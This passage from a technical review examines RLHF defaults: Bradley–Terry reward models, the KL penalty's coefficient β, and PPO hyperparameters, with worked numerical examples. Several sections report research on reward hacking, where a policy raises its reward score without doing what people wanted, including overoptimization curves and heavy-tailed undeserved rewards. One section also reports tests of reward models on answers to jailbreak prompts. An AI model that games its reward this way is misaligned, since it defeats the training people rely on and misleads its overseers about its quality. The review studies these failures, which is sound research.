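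Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions in the United States and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth +10 to the low-income students. On average it is worth +1.2. But users prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores an answer with the information 1.39 below one without it. The labels would be the same if the information were worth +1,000 to the low-income students.

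Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. This is as much an objection to pairwise data as to the Bradley–Terry model, and a different loss would not remove it. They also show that if the variation between judges is the same for every response, the reward model ranks responses in order of average benefit. They do not regard the average as always the better guide, since it can give a lot of power to a small group with extreme preferences.

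They tested the idea on a public Anthropic dataset in which judges labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the judge's instruction as input. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher.

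| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels | Variation explained by the text (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a modified reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one number. The drop to 0.53 is a sign of hidden context, and a developer could look for such a drop without knowing how the judges differed. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom of its range, one version of the modified model preferred the harmful answer only 13.4 percent of the time, with 66.2 percent agreement on helpfulness. When they used the average of the range, the same version preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time, which was worse than the standard model. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train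 a policy to see whether this difference between reward models carries over.

Some of the missing information may have been available when developers collected the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of judge requires rankings of three or more responses, rather than pairwise choices. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), labellers often rank several responses, but developers usually split these rankings into pairs.

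### Preferences that look certain

In most preference datasets, each pair has a single label, so the preferred response has a 100 percent win rate. The Bradley–Terry model can match that rate only with an infinite gap between the two rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the best policy would then never give the losing response, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty stops working. The real preference may be much weaker than the labels suggest. If 80 percent of people prefer response A, three judges will still all choose it about half the time.

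The same paper identifies a milder form of the problem. Because the score is a logarithm of odds, raising a response's win rate from 98 to 98.7 percent adds as much to its score as raising it from 50 to 60 percent. Most people would presumably value the second improvement more.

In practice, a separate reward model gives some protection against unbounded score gaps. Its scores stay finite because training stops early or penalises large values. It also gives similar responses similar scores, so conflicting labels on related pairs limit the gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore consider unbounded gaps a greater danger for DPO, which uses the Bradley–Terry model without training a separate reward model.

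### Replacing the score

A model can read two responses together and predict which one people will prefer, instead of scoring each response separately. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train such a model and then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the 70 percent cycle, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

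Groups with different but internally consistent preferences can produce a cycle of this kind when their votes are pooled. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of nearly equal size. A tiny change in the sizes of the groups changes which answer the reward model scores highest. A policy that simply maximises the score then switches to that answer, while the Nash policy changes only slightly.

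They also show that a response's score depends on the responses it was compared with. If the data in the first example contained twice as many comparisons of A with B, A would get the highest score, even though nobody's preferences had changed. In the ideal case, the preference model doesn't depend on which responses were compared, so developers could keep it when the policy changes and add new data.

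The experimental support for the Nash approach is thin. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as judge, the best Nash variant beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8 percent of comparisons. A variant that trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8 percent. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, because the two used different learned models.

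Reading responses in pairs also takes more computation, since 16 responses need only 16 individual scores but 120 pairwise comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each response a vector, a list of numbers, and computing each preference from the two vectors' lengths and the angle between them. Three vectors of length 0.99, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70 percent cycle. If each vector has two numbers and one of them is fixed, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

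Zhang and colleagues report that their model consistently outperformed a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It was nearly perfect on cyclic preferences, where the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. They created the cyclic test themselves, so the result shows that their model can represent cycles, but not how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

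### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply to the critics that many uses of a reward model need only the correct order of responses. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick the same response after any change to the scores that preserves their order, so the model's exact probabilities don't matter for this use.

Other methods might therefore do as well. Sun and colleagues tried an ordinary classifier, which sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and used its log-odds as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, they used each method to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifier did better overall, though the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The tested error rates ran from 5 to 38 percent, a range they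 consider realistic for human judges, so real datasets may often favour the classifier.

The researchers simulated the judges in these runs by taking true scores from an existing reward model and adding errors that followed the Bradley–Terry curve. The classifier therefore outperformed the Bradley–Terry model on data that fit that model's assumptions, which strengthens the case that the Bradley–Terry loss isn't necessary. But the data had a single correct order, without cycles or groups with different preferences, so the runs don't address the objections raised by Munos, Siththaranjan and their colleagues.

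The reply also applies less well to PPO, which weighs the size of the score against the KL penalty. In the 60/40 example with β at 0.2, doubling the score gap keeps the order the same but raises A's share from 88 to 98 percent. Sun and colleagues did not run PPO, partly because 12,000 runs would have cost too much.

Sun and colleagues also defend the model against the objection that it gets too little data. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by people's votes, had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, whereas most responses in a reward model's training data appear in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can still learn the true scores, up to a constant, if it has enough comparisons and similar responses have similar values. The proof doesn't require the two responses to answer the same prompt, although preference datasets are normally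 built that way. In their experiments, which used a simulated judge, comparing answers to different prompts worked better, but human judges might find such comparisons harder.

### What the code adds to the formula

The formula needs one score per response, which the code usually reads at the end-of-text token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a standard recipe that also applies the training loss only at that token. The score can vary widely between tokens. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a summary ends with "leave me alone?" and the scores are −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token.

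The code finds the end token by looking for the first padding token and going back one place. If a user has made the end token double as padding, the code picks the question mark before the end token and returns 0.24 instead of 0.65. This may do no harm if training and scoring both make the same mistake, but if only one does, the code reads the score from a position where training never adjusted it.

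TRL's reward trainer also uses only the last token. The reward-model code in DeepSpeed-Chat and in trlX's summarisation example instead computes the loss at every position from the first token where the two responses differ, then averages. PPO still gets only the final score. The averaged loss also trains the model to score unfinished responses, but it compares the tenth token of one response with the tenth token of the other, which may be at a different point in its argument. Papers using either loss can print the same equation, so readers would have to check the code to find out which one the researchers used.

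The layer that produces the score starts from random weights. OpenAI's summarisation paper gives the spread of these weights as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the network, but Huang and colleagues found that the code uses 1/√(d + 1). When d is 2,048, the second value is about 45 times the first.

The loss also depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't determine their overall level. For Huang and colleagues' middle-sized reward model, the average score on held-out data was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across training runs that differed only in their random seed. Like OpenAI, they shift the scores after training so that the human-written summaries average zero.

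Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes another solution, an extra loss term that pulls the scores towards zero. The term is the square of the two scores' sum, multiplied by a coefficient. TRL leaves it off by default, and the documentation's example uses a coefficient of 0.01. EasyDeL, another training library, has the same option but turns it on by default, with a coefficient of 0.1. Users who keep each library's defaults will therefore train what both call a Bradley–Terry reward model with different losses.

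Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best, but centring matters when the code combines the scores with a fixed reward. Huang and colleagues, for example, give any response without an end token a reward of −1. This is a heavy penalty if finished responses typically score 5, but if they typically score −5, the policy gets a higher reward by never finishing. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score instead would avoid the problem.

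### Other losses and what the libraries offer

The standard loss also doesn't depend on how strongly a judge preferred the winner. OpenAI's summarisation data include a confidence number from 1 to 9 for many comparisons. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model matched the judges' choices on 80 percent of comparisons marked 1 and 77 percent of those marked 9, but only about 58 percent of those marked 4 or 6. They found the high agreement at 1 puzzling, but the most likely explanation is that 1 and 9 mean a strong preference for one summary or the other, and the numbers in the middle mean a near tie.

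Several proposals would use this information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a margin, a minimum gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) lets the margin vary between pairs. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds ties to the model, and *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a family of losses that accept graded comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution. The last two include the Bradley–Terry model as a special case, so a library could adopt either and still reproduce older results.

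The libraries have mostly kept the Bradley–Terry model so far. TRL's documentation still defines the reward trainer's loss by the Bradley–Terry formula, and in October 2026 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* called the model the standard architecture. TRL also has a trainer for Munos and colleagues' Nash method, but it isn't part of the library's stable set. The evidence doesn't yet point to one replacement. The comparisons by Munos, Siththaranjan, Zhang, Sun and their colleagues all come from researchers who were proposing an alternative, and each group used a different test.

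The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore a structural default, and whether it is also an unexamined assumption depends on the study. Researchers who use a reward model to pick the best of several summaries can probably rely on the loss without discussing it. They do need to discuss it if they conclude that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied or favours majority opinion, because in the second example the loss and a small β are enough to produce both effects.

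## The KL penalty and its coefficient

The weight of the KL penalty, β, determines how far a gap between two scores moves the policy. The libraries adopted the penalty from OpenAI's 2019 work, and users generally expect it to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Later tests only partly support that expectation, and TRL's GRPO trainer now leaves the penalty off by default.

### The objective and its best policy

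The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x, it averages the log-ratio in the penalty over the responses that the policy writes:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The result is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The full objective, with E for the average over the policy's responses, is:

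J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Exactly one policy maximises it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the result by rewriting the objective as a single divergence, which comes to:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when π equals π*.

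Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 1, the better response gets a weight of e, or 2.72, against 1 for the other, so the best policy gives it 73 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the weight is e^10, about 22,000, and the share is above 99.99 percent. Always giving the better response would raise the average reward by 0.5 and move the policy 0.69 nats from the reference model. The penalty for that move is 0.07 when β is 0.1, well below the gain in reward, but 0.69 when β is 1, which is more than the gain.

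If the rewards were 10 and 0, a β of 1 would already put the probability of the better response above 99.99 percent. A default β therefore means little unless the user knows the scale of the rewards. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the rewards had a standard deviation of 1 and β started at 0.15, so a response's odds over another rose nearly 800-fold if it scored one standard deviation higher.

In practice, training may stop well short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best policy for one sentiment task because they had chosen the reward function themselves. They sampled many continuations from the starting model and weighted each by e^(r/β). After two million training episodes, their PPO policy still earned clearly less reward than the best policy at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

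### From melodies to a fixed coefficient

Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought the penalty to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), a paper on generating melodies. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody and found, as others had, that its tunes wandered. They then used reinforcement learning to reward notes that followed rules of music theory and to penalise divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. They relied on both the rules and the data because the rules could not capture what makes a melody beautiful and the data alone did not produce structure. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the original network's.

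Jaques and colleagues also wanted the melodies to stay varied. The penalty helps because it has two parts, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates in a short lemma:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y | x)]

H is the entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The other part rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version with only this second part, for which the best policy always picks the highest-valued note.

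Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2 and ran into a practical problem. Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each update:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

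If the target KL is 6 nats and the policy's KL is 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. If the KL stays at 9, β doubles in about 35 updates. The researchers set the target at 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text. For summaries, they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

With a fixed β, the developer chooses how heavily to penalize divergence from the reference model, and the resulting divergence depends on the training run. The controller instead adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a target the developer chooses. Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller to make experiments comparable, but it also compensates for the scale of the rewards, which a fixed β does not. If someone multiplies all the rewards by ten, the policy moves further from the reference model, and β rises until the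 divergence returns to the target.

TRL kept the controller until version 0.11.4, according to Lambert, and its developers deleted it when they rewrote the trainer. Lambert describes the usual practice since then as a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no penalty. The library open-instruct fixes β at 0.05, and EasyDeL uses 0.04 for GRPO.

### Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

A policy hacks its reward when it raises the score without doing what people wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked each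 policy with the large one, whose score they called the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Past the peak, more training makes the policy worse, as judged by the simulated people.

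Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient and found no measurable difference in the gold score at the same divergence. If the penalty prevented hacking, it should have raised that score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, as early stopping would. It also raised the small model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

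Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings, so their test of one default depends on several others. Even if the result holds, the penalty has some use, because stopping early helps if the policy would otherwise pass the peak. But β contains no information about where the peak is. To choose β well, a developer needs fresh human judgments or some other independent measure, and could use that same measure to decide when to stop.

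Some TRL users have treated a high KL divergence as a warning sign even with the penalty active. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) left the controller on, tried starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats. The paper reports that larger divergences went with repetitive reward hacking.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. It shows that whether the penalty can work, even in principle, depends on how often very large errors occur. The error distribution has a light tail if large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly.

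If undeserved reward has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL penalty, whatever the value of β, while nearly all its responses stay the same. Suppose the reference model produces a response with an undeserved reward of at least t with probability 1/t². One response in a million then gets at least 1,000 extra. A policy that produces such responses 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 in average reward and moves only 0.08 nats from the reference model. If the extra reward is at least 1,000,000 per response, the policy needs only one such response in 100,000 for the same gain, and moves 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the same gain would take about 10 nats in both cases.

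Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the penalty's favour. If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β enough makes the best policy's average true value arbitrarily high. They doubt that the two are independent in practice.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. In the most realistic test, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, so their tails were light. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. The catastrophic case therefore does not seem to apply to these two reward models, although a future reward could have heavier tails. They conclude that the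 penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with flawed rewards.

They are more worried about the controller. When it holds the divergence at a target, a policy that already earns large undeserved rewards can gain more by making its hacks more extreme and letting its ordinary responses get worse. They base this argument on a toy model and did not test it experimentally.

### Variety and collapse

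*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) defends the penalty even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Giving the same answer every time is a failure for a model that writes stories or holds conversations. The paper also lists studies of translation, dialogue and code in which maximising reward made text less fluent or less varied.

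On their account, the reference model is a prior, which describes how plausible each response is before the reward is considered. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and combining the two by Bayes' rule gives the posterior π*. The penalty is then part of the definition of the target, and reinforcement learning is one way to approximate that target. This separates two kinds of failure that are easy to confuse, specifying the wrong target and failing to reach the right one in training.

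Some researchers nevertheless blame the regularised objective itself for the loss of variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues gave their 2026 conference paper the title *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that the policy gives almost the same response every time, and the formula for π* shows how a penalty meant to preserve variety can allow it. Take two good answers that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards of 1.00 and 0.95:

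| β | Share of the slightly better answer under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% |

A reward difference of 0.05 between two answers could easily be noise in the reward model. With a β of 0.01, the value in trlX's and OpenRLHF's published settings, that difference is enough to nearly eliminate the lower-scoring answer. If the rewards are exactly equal, the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions, so an answer that was rare before training stays rare.

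*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. If the reference model gives every response some probability, π* does too. The proof is correct, but it gives no useful lower bound on that probability. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 0.01, the worse response keeps a probability of about 4 in 10^44, which is too low for it ever to be sampled in practice.

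A real network may give less varied answers than the formula implies. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a small β makes π* almost the same as the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which can be quite varied. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the network may be unable to represent this distribution exactly. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that the objective then favours whichever available policy is correct most often, even if that policy repeats a few safe answers and the next most accurate policy is far more varied.

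The path that training takes can also cause problems. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified policy trained with exact gradients. This policy can come close to the highest possible reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after the probability of the best responses has shrunk exponentially. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the policy towards mode collapse, and that the penalty counteracts this only if it is carefully tuned. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that β controls only how close the policy stays to the reference model.

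These criticisms are compatible with the Bayesian account, because strong evidence makes any posterior narrow. But they show that calling π* a posterior doesn't justify a particular β. Korbak and colleagues themselves say their view offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

### Verifiable rewards and a default of zero

A learned reward model is reliable only for responses similar to its training data, which was one of the main reasons Ziegler and colleagues kept the policy close to the reference model. A program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution works equally well however much the policy has changed. Its reward is also bounded, so the policy cannot collect the very large, undeserved rewards of the heavy-tailed case. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A policy can still exploit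 a badly written check, but fixing the check is usually better than keeping the policy close to the reference model, which addresses the problem only indirectly.

A small β also has little effect on how often the best policy is correct. With rewards of 1 and 0 and EasyDeL's GRPO default of 0.04, the best policy's odds of a correct answer are e^25, or about 70 billion, times the reference model's. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it more than 99.99 percent of the time, so lowering β to zero can hardly improve accuracy. Lowering it to zero has more effect on the choice among correct answers. With any positive β, the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions among them, whereas at zero every mixture of correct answers is equally good.

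TRL's default KL coefficient for GRPO became zero in 2025, and the documentation for version 0.22.1 already includes the change. Hugging Face justifies it with three papers from March of that year. The documentation cites Open-Reasoner-Zero as an example of a study that found the penalty inessential, and papers on DAPO and "R1-Zero-like" training as evidence that leaving it out had become common practice. All three papers concern problems with checkable answers.

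The trainer sets β to zero by default for every kind of reward, including a learned reward model. Hugging Face's opening demonstration trains on general chat prompts and rewards responses for containing more distinct letters. Maximising this reward does not require sensible text, and the default settings include no penalty for abandoning it. Hugging Face's recipe for a DeepSeek-R1-style model sets β to 0.001 instead.

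Setting β to zero saves memory and time because the program no longer needs the reference model. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists this as the effect of its own default of zero. Setting β to zero also removes the restraint on the model and, in TRL, the record of the divergence, which is logged only when β is not zero. Lambert notes that practitioners watch this curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Users of the default settings therefore have to find such problems another way. A program can still keep the reference model just for measurement, as in a run Lambert shows with β at zero, where the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed for about a million episodes.

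Some developers of large models have also dropped the penalty. Pan found that 4 of 13 technical reports on large open models describe removing it. Models in the other nine reports may also have been trained without it, since some reports include few details about training. Lambert adds that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recent Kimi recipes have no reference model.

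The most direct evidence in Lambert's lecture comes from TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, which Lambert helped develop. The team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose a β of zero. A team that cared more about stability could reasonably have kept the penalty.

Removing the penalty still leaves some restraint on the policy. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the starting model. Lambert also cites research showing that a model learning from its own responses tends to settle on solutions close to where it started, even without a penalty.

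### When the penalty steadies training

The case for setting the KL coefficient to zero is weaker when an outdated copy of the policy generates the responses. This happens in asynchronous training, where some processors generate responses while others update the policy, so that neither group has to wait. The policy then learns from responses that it might no longer generate.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. They let the copy lag by 5, 10 or 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilized it. A seven-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on mathematics problems at a lag of 10. The result held for two of the four ways they tried of computing the penalty, while the other two were themselves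 unstable.

Shah and colleagues found that, for β between 0.05 and 1, lower values gave better results on mathematics when the responses were up to date. The same library default could therefore improve one user's results and worsen another's, even with the same model and reward, depending on how their processors share the work. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

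Newer recipes for agents deal with stale responses more directly. According to Lambert, TMax was unstable on tasks with more than ten turns but not on those with fewer than five, and the main danger was drift from the copy that wrote the responses, not from the starting model. The GLM-5 and Kimi teams leave a token out of the update when its probability under the copy being trained differs too much from its probability under the copy that wrote it. This requires neither a reference model nor β.

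## PPO as the standard training algorithm

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on games and simulated robots, restrains how much the policy changes in each update. This adds to the KL penalty, which restrains change over the whole training run. PPO became the usual algorithm for RLHF largely because the field's founding papers used it, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues note in *Back to Basics* (2024). The libraries adopted many of its settings too. Later experiments found that one of these settings, λ = 0.95, can determine whether PPO performs as well as competing algorithms.

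### One round of training

A round starts with a batch of prompts (512 in Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs). The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the program records the probability the policy assigned to each token. The reward model then scores each complete response.

The program then gives every token a reward, which is its share of the KL penalty. The last token's reward also includes the score. In their 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the text "usually, he would", where "usually" is the prompt and the other three tokens are the response. The table uses their probabilities, their score of 0.4 and OpenAI's β of 0.15. The predictions in the fourth column are hypothetical.

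| Token | Log of policy's probability over reference model's | Reward | Value model's prediction before the token | Error δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| he | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| would | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The error in the value model's prediction at token t is:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_{t+1} − V_t

Here r_t is the token's reward, V_t the prediction before the token and V_{t+1} the prediction after it, which is zero once the response has ended. For the comma, this gives 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.05. The advantage, which measures how much better a token turned out than predicted, also includes the errors at later tokens, with shrinking weights:

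A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

This formula is called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The comma's advantage is positive even though its own error is negative, because the rest of the response went better than predicted. The code then shifts and rescales the advantages to have a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, so only a token's advantage relative to the others matters.

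PPO next makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. For each token, it maximises:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

The ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising the probability improves the clipped objective only up to 0.12. With a negative advantage, lowering it helps only down to 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but the ratio can still leave the range because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

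The value model trains at the same time, minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the rewards. After four passes over the batch, the program discards the responses and the policy generates new ones. Huang and colleagues repeated this for almost 2,000 rounds, until the policy had generated a million summaries.

Clipping has no effect on the first update on each batch, because the policy has not changed yet and every ratio is exactly 1. It therefore never affects a run that makes only one update per batch.

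### Settings from games and robots

The discount γ determines how much a later reward counts. Game-playing programs often use 0.99, but OpenAI's RLHF code uses 1, so the final score counts in full at every token. With 0.99, the first token of a 53-token summary would get credit for only 59 percent of the score, and the discount would favor shorter summaries.

λ determines how far an advantage relies on the value model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* describes the two extremes. At λ = 0, a token's advantage depends only on its own reward and the value model's next prediction, which gives low variance (little random scatter between samples) but high bias (systematic error) if the predictions are wrong. At λ = 1, it uses all the reward that actually followed, which gives low bias and high variance. In the table's example, the comma's advantage would be −0.05 at λ = 0 and 0.16 at λ = 1, so the setting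 can decide whether a token becomes more or less likely.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the default GAE λ of 0.95 to Atari games and MuJoCo, a robot simulator. Rewards there add up over an episode, so the totals vary a lot and reducing variance is worth some bias. A language model, by contrast, usually gets one score at the end of its response. Ziegler and colleagues took such values from the 2017 code, and Huang and colleagues kept the settings from OpenAI's summarisation work except the learning rate. Neither group gives a reason for 0.95.

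The default of λ = 0.95 in generalized advantage estimation probably survived because it did little harm on the first tasks. In OpenAI's 24-token story continuations, the error at the last token still counted toward the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.31. In a 53-token summary the weight is 0.07, and over a thousand tokens it is practically zero. In a long response, the outcome then affects the training of the first tokens only through the value model's predictions.

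The clip range of 0.2 sets the limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The program multiplies the value model's loss by the value coefficient of 0.1, then adds it to the policy's loss. In OpenAI's 2019 design, where both losses train the same network, the coefficient keeps the value loss from dominating. It probably matters much less in TRL's current trainer, which has a separate value model. Common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore gradient size, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, so multiplying a separate network's whole loss by 0.1 hardly changes its updates.

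### The 2024 reproduction

Huang and colleagues were the first to openly reproduce how OpenAI's summarisation results improve with model size. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately in each of the three training steps, but Huang and colleagues used 3e-6 throughout so that other researchers could repeat the work without a search.

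GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time, and the two larger sizes both outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned models, but length alone does not explain the gain, because the PPO models won more often at every length. Their win rate also rose with length, and the experiment cannot show whether GPT-3.5 favours long summaries or the longer ones were better.

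Two of the four runs at the smallest model size were over-optimised. They produced summaries without spaces, which won less than 20 percent of comparisons, and ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85. The reward model may have contributed more to this than PPO did. GPT-3.5, which judged the comparisons, agreed with the two larger reward models on 73 and 77 percent of pairs, but with the smallest, which was used to train the small policy, on only about 40 percent.

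The reproduction is good evidence that PPO works with these settings on short summaries. It provides little evidence about whether other settings would work better, because reward whitening was the only part of PPO that Huang and colleagues tested both on and off.

### Details that can ruin a run

Huang and colleagues describe more than 20 implementation details, including three that can each leave PPO without a usable signal if implemented incorrectly.

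The end-of-text trick gives a fixed reward of −1 to any response without an end token. The policy always generates 53 tokens, even after an end token, and the code replaces everything after the first end token with padding. The −1 replaces a score that would be meaningless and also trains the policy to finish within the limit. Huang and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had done something similar, because its released model always finished within the limit. The 2019 code had a cruder version for story continuations, which gave −1 to any text without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

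Giving a fixed score of −1 to responses without an end-of-text token works only if the policy has learned to stop. It may not learn this when padding and end-of-text share a token. Nearly every response during PPO training would then get the same −1, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

Dropout has to be off because it distorts the probability ratio. If it makes a token's probability 0.10 in one computation and 0.13 in the next, the ratio is 1.3, which is outside the clip range even though the policy's weights have not changed.

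Huang and colleagues describe a related mistake in their blog post. A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, so the code has to apply the same temperature when it computes the probabilities for PPO. When they left this step out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

The post also explains why OpenAI's settings led to more aggressive updates with PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, which keeps steps from becoming huge when gradients are tiny. In PyTorch's version, under the usual settings, the constant effectively starts at about 3 percent of its full size and then grows, so early steps can be much larger. After two epochs, the largest probability ratio was 1.81 with PyTorch's version and 1.23 with OpenAI's. With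 GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, one run on the sentiment task reached a KL divergence of 17.5.

Zheng and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of PPO's instability and identified constraints on the policy as the key factor in making PPO work. They proposed PPO-max, a variant designed for stable training. Their workshop paper, *Delve into PPO*, appears to be a version of the better-known *Secrets of RLHF*.

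### The case against PPO's machinery

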